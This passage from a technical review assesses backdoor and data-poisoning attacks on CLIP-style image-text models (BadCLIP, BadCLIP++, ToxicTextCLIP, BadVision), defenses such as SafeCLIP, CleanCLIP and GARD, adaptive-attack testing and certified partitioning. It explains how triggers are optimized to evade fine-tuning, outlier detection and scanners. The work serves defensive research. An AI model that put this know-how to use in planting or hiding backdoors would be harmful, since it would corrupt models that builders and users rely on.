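| Fine-tuning, CleanCLIP | Ordinary fine-tuning disturbs the backdoor | BadCLIP, with a trigger resembling the target | 93% and 90% ASR |

### Captions that read naturally

*ToxicTextCLIP* uses fluent captions that describe the wrong class in a setting typical of that class. The captions are still false, so this is dirty-label poison, and a CLIP-score threshold removed 94% of it in tests by Li and colleagues. *ToxicTextCLIP* did not test the attack against such a filter.

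The researchers trained CLIP models from scratch for ten passes over a million pairs from CC3M or YFCC. For targeted poisoning, they planted 840 pairs, 35 for each of 24 photographs. For the backdoors, they paired pictures of boats with captions about other subjects and added a trigger to the text, either a rare word or a polite sentence. The rare-word attack needed only 100 pairs. A backdoor succeeded if a search containing the trigger returned a boat as its first result (Hit@1). The attackers did not know the victim's architecture and prepared the captions with a different CLIP model.

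| Defense | Targeted, CC3M (ASR) | Targeted, YFCC (ASR) | Word trigger, CC3M (Hit@1) | Sentence trigger, CC3M (Hit@1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.83% | 91.67% | 92.66% | 98.68% |
| RoCLIP | 70.83% | 75.00% | 48.21% | 91.15% |
| SafeCLIP | 64.17% | 54.17% | 29.72% | 60.96% |
| CleanCLIP | 75.00% | 83.33% | 90.66% | 86.63% |

The paper's headline figures, 95.83% and 98.68%, are for undefended models. All three defenses weakened the attack, and SafeCLIP usually weakened it the most, but none came close to stopping it.

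The captions only partly explain the attack's success against SafeCLIP. The 840 pairs make up 0.084% of the data, more than the 0.05% for which Yang and colleagues designed the defense. In the same test, an older attack that used ordinary captions of the false class succeeded 25% of the time against SafeCLIP, although the defense had stopped similar attacks completely in the SafeCLIP paper. The word-trigger attack is stronger evidence against SafeCLIP because it used 100 pairs, far below the defense's limit for backdoors.

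The targeted results are also imprecise. RoCLIP failed on 17 of the 24 photographs, which is compatible with a true failure rate from about 50% to 87%. SafeCLIP's 64.17% doesn't match a whole number of photographs out of 24, so it may be an average over several runs or a misprint.

Filtering out badly written captions would not help much. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable text is to a language model, was 409 for the poisoned captions and 755 for ordinary web captions, so a filter for odd text would tend to remove clean captions first. ONION, a defense that flags out-of-place words, detected only about 3% of the captions with the sentence trigger.

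### Accurate captions need more poison

Clean-label backdoors need more poisoned pairs than backdoors with false captions because the model can match each picture to its caption without the trigger. If the model assigns 90% probability to a banana picture's accurate caption but only 1% to a false banana caption on a dog picture, the CLIP loss pushes the false pair together about ten times as strongly.

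In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the clean-label attack used roughly seven times as many poisoned pairs as the ordinary patch attack on ResNet-50, and it rarely worked on a vision transformer with the same number.

The supply of suitable pictures also limits the attacker. Huang and colleagues' attack used about 1,600 poisoned banana pictures. Another group took 1,900 banana pictures from CC3M to optimize a trigger. A large share of the banana pictures in the clean-label test may therefore have been poisoned. In a dataset of billions, an attacker would control a much smaller share, and the model would have many more clean banana pictures to learn from.

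In return, the attacker gets poison that is harder to find, both for caption filters and for outlier detection.

As a compromise, the poisoned captions in *BadCLIP++* keep the original description and also mention the attacker's class. Making only this change to the older BadCLIP attack lowered its attack success rate from 98.8% to 63.2%, and from 89.6% to 24.0% after the CleanCLIP defense. Hiding the mismatch between image and caption this way made the backdoor weaker and easier to remove, but other changes restored its strength.

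### Triggers that resemble the target

*BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) optimizes a small patch so that a clean CLIP model already places patched images near pictures and captions of bananas. The backdoor then requires only small changes to the weights. Fine-tuning on real banana pictures does little to undo it, because the patched images lie in the same region of embedding space as the real ones.

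BadCLIP fine-tuned OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP on 500,000 image-text pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. After a defender fine-tuned the model on 100,000 clean pairs, BadCLIP's attack success rate was still 92.5%, compared with 64.5% for an ordinary patch. After CleanCLIP, the rates were 89.6% for BadCLIP and 17.1% for the patch. When the trusted pairs came from a different source, SBU Captions, BadCLIP's rate was still 87.2%.

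Optimizing the trigger toward both the captions and the pictures worked better than optimizing it toward either alone. After CleanCLIP, the ASR was 87.6% with both, 74.5% with only the captions, and 65.2% with only the pictures.

BadCLIP also evaded DECREE, which flags encoders that score below 0.1. The BadCLIP encoder scored 0.136, close to the clean encoder's 0.167, while encoders backdoored by four other attacks scored between 0.017 and 0.054. Later repair methods did better against BadCLIP, and GARD reduced its ASR to below 1%.

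*BadCLIP++* tested both versions of the attack against several defenses, including CleanerCLIP, which Xun and colleagues had designed to counter BadCLIP:

| Defense | ASR, BadCLIP | ASR, BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 92.5% | 99.99% |
| CleanCLIP | 89.6% | 99.98% |
| CleanerCLIP | 1.6% | 96.3% |
| UBT, which finds suspicious pairs and makes the model forget them | 0.02% | 98.7% |
| RoCLIP | 90.1% | 97.1% |
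| SafeCLIP | 0.12% | 0.37% |

The abstract of *BadCLIP++* reports an attack success rate above 99.90% under all nineteen defenses, but in the paper's own results, SafeCLIP stopped the attack almost completely. The paper calls SafeCLIP impractical because clean accuracy was only 15%. However, even without an attack, clean accuracy with SafeCLIP was 21%, about what other models reach when trained from scratch on CC3M. If the researchers also trained the SafeCLIP models from scratch, the small dataset mostly explains the low accuracy, and the trigger would have lost its advantage because it was optimized for a model that already recognized bananas.

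The strongest version of BadCLIP++ requires control of training, which someone who plants pairs on the web doesn't have. When the attack changed only the data, its ASR after CleanCLIP was 81.1%. Poison prepared with a ResNet-50 also worked on a vision transformer, with an ASR of 98.7%, so the attacker doesn't need to know the builder's encoder. All of these tests poisoned the fine-tuning data, at a rate of 0.3%. It remains unclear how well such triggers work when a few hundred pairs are planted in a web-scale pretraining dataset.

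BadVision threatens only people who download an encoder, because the attacker trains the encoder together with the whole-image trigger. According to Liu and Zhang, vision-language models built on such an encoder inherit the backdoor and describe more than 99% of triggered images as the attacker wants. Repairing only the language side would leave the backdoored encoder in place.

### What a fair adaptive test requires

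BadCLIP and BadVision exploit weaknesses that many defenses share. An adaptive attack goes further, because its designer optimizes it against one particular defense. A low ASR against older attacks may only mean that nobody has tried this yet. A convincing test should meet several conditions:

- The attacker knows the whole method and its settings, but not details a real attacker couldn't learn, such as the random numbers used in training.
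- The attack targets the complete defense as a builder would run it, including any filtering or repair that follows.
- The attacker can choose a new trigger, target class, set of captions and number of poisoned pairs.
- The attacker's access fits the situation. Someone who can only plant pairs must not also control training.
- The adaptive attack does at least as well as the ordinary one. If it does worse, the optimization has probably failed, and the result is weak evidence for the defense.
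- The defender fixes all thresholds in advance and releases the code, so that other groups can try to break the method.

Such tests take a lot of compute for defenses that change pretraining. Training one model on CC3M takes about 100 GPU-hours, so 50 attempts to improve an attack would take about 5,000. Real attackers are also limited by this compute requirement, and they can't see the rest of the dataset. Repair methods take much less compute to test. GARD, for example, takes 43 minutes on one GPU.

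### GARD against attackers who know it

Wang and colleagues tested GARD against two adaptive strategies. In both, the attacker controls training and knows GARD's searches, losses and settings.

In the first strategy, the attacker rehearses the repair. Every five training steps, the attacker copies the model, applies two GARD updates to the copy and measures whether the trigger still works. If $\theta$ are the original weights, $G(\theta)$ the repaired ones and $\mathcal{L}$ the attacker's loss, the exact correction to the original model would be

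$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}(G(\theta)) = J_G(\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}\big|_{G(\theta)}$$

The matrix $J_G$ describes how a small change to the original weights alters the repaired ones. Calculating it takes a lot of compute, so Wang and colleagues replaced it with the identity matrix, as if every change passed through the repair unaltered.

In the second strategy, the attacker runs GARD's own searches during training and trains the model to resist the changes they find, aiming to leave GARD with little to correct.

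| Strategy | BadCLIP, before repair | BadCLIP, after | BadVision, before repair | BadVision, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary attack) | 99.94% | 0.82% | 99.56% | 0.63% |
| Rehearsing the repair | 99.58% | 0.01% | 99.84% | 0.76% |
| Resisting the searches | 97.01% | 0.09% | 99.77% | 0.06% |

After repair, every ASR was below 1% and clean accuracy stayed above 60%. But three of the four adaptive attacks did worse than the ordinary attacks they were meant to improve, and the fourth was hardly better, so the adaptive attacks may have been poorly optimized. The rehearsal covers only two updates, whereas the full repair makes about 3,100 (ten passes over 20,000 images in batches of 64). In the second strategy, the attacker trains the model much as GARD does, which may weaken the backdoor before the repair begins.

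A stronger attacker could simulate many more updates or calculate their effect more precisely. Wang and colleagues also ran the adaptive tests only on ViT-B/32 and did not include BadCLIP++ among their attacks. They designed both adaptive strategies themselves and had little reason to keep looking for one that worked.

Attackers could also look for triggers that neither search finds. A larger trigger may not be enough, since GARD also removed a backdoor with a 40-by-40-pixel patch even though it searches with a 32-by-32 patch. Ordinary objects are more promising, as are scenes like those in the semantic-level backdoors for image generators. GARD's searches change only images, so they can't directly find a trigger in the text encoder.

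### Who has tested the other defenses

Several other defenses have faced attacks designed with their weaknesses in mind:

| Defense | Designer of the attack | What the attacker did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoCLIP | Its developers | Chose related classes, such as bees and butterflies | Defense still worked |
| DECREE | Its developers | Trained an encoder with a patch trigger to evade the scan | Evaded, but ASR fell to 70% |
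| DECREE | Liu and Zhang | Trained an encoder with a whole-image trigger to ignore other perturbations | Evaded, ASR at least 98% |
| CleanCLIP | Liang and colleagues | Made the trigger resemble the target | 90% ASR |
| T2IShield's FTT test | Wu, Pan and colleagues | Changed only a few blocks of the denoising network | About 10% of triggers detected |

The attacks run by defenders did little damage or lost strength, while those run by attackers succeeded. Neither group's results are a fair sample, because it is hard to publish a new attack that fails or a new defense that its own developers have broken.

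Siyuan Liang co-authored both attacks (BadCLIP and BadCLIP++) and defenses (CleanerCLIP and the adversarial defense by Kuang and colleagues). Researchers who know a defense well are well placed to break it, and BadCLIP++ did defeat CleanerCLIP. Tests by a group with no stake in either the attacks or the defenses would still be more convincing.

Outlier detection needs to be tested against attacks that try to lower the outlier score. None of the ten attacks in the main experiments by Huang and colleagues does this. DAO caught only 68% of the poison in *BadCLIP++*, but in the same test it also caught just 78% of the poison that used an ordinary patch, which Huang and colleagues had detected almost perfectly. The difference between the papers therefore comes partly from the setup. An attacker who optimized the poison against DAO directly might evade it more often.

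### Could a defense come with a guarantee?

A certified defense guarantees that no attack within a stated limit can change a prediction, so it doesn't depend on anyone's skill at designing attacks. For data poisoning, the best-known approach is partition-based certification:

1. Assign each training pair to one of $k$ separate shares by a fixed rule, such as a hash of the pair itself.
2. Train one model on each share, without using anything from the others.
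3. Let all $k$ models classify an image, and choose the class with the most votes.

A planted pair ends up in only one share, so it can corrupt only one model. If that model switches its vote from the leading class $A$ to the runner-up $B$, the lead shrinks by two. With $n_A$ and $n_B$ votes for these classes, no set of $r$ planted pairs can change the result as long as

$$2r < n_A - n_B$$

This holds for clean-label poison, unknown triggers and targeted poisoning alike, because it makes no assumption about what the planted pairs contain.

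The difficulty is the number of models. Suppose the leading class is ahead by 40% of the votes. Withstanding $r$ pairs then takes more than $2r/0.4 = 5r$ models. For a dataset of 400 million pairs, this gives:

| Planted pairs to withstand | Models needed | Training pairs per model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 25 million |
| 300 | 1,501 | 266,000 |
| 40,000 (0.01%) | 200,001 | 2,000 |

Some targeted attacks on CC3M needed only three poisoned pairs, but an attacker could plant far more in a web-scale dataset. Withstanding even 300 would leave each model with about a quarter of a million training pairs, assuming the models agree by a margin of 40%. Such weak models would rarely agree that strongly, since CLIP models trained on a million pairs reached only about 10% accuracy on ImageNet. If the margin fell to 5%, withstanding 300 poisoned pairs would take more than 12,000 models with about 33,000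 training pairs each, and these would agree even less.

Training need not take more compute than usual, because the shares add up to the original dataset. Classifying an image does take more, because all 1,501 encoders have to run. Voting also produces only a class. Separately trained models have different embedding spaces, so a builder can't combine their embeddings into one for an image search or a vision-language model.

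Ordinary data cleaning can also break the guarantee. If a filter keeps the best-scoring 30% of all pairs, a planted pair can push a clean pair from another share below the cutoff and so affect a second model. Removing near-duplicates and outliers causes the same problem. A fixed CLIP-score threshold avoids it, but only if the attacker hasn't poisoned the scoring model.

Partitioning is more practical for a small classifier trained on the embeddings of an existing encoder. Training sixteen such classifiers takes little compute, and each image needs to pass through the encoder only once. But the guarantee covers only the classifiers' training data, and a backdoor in the encoder could mislead all sixteen.
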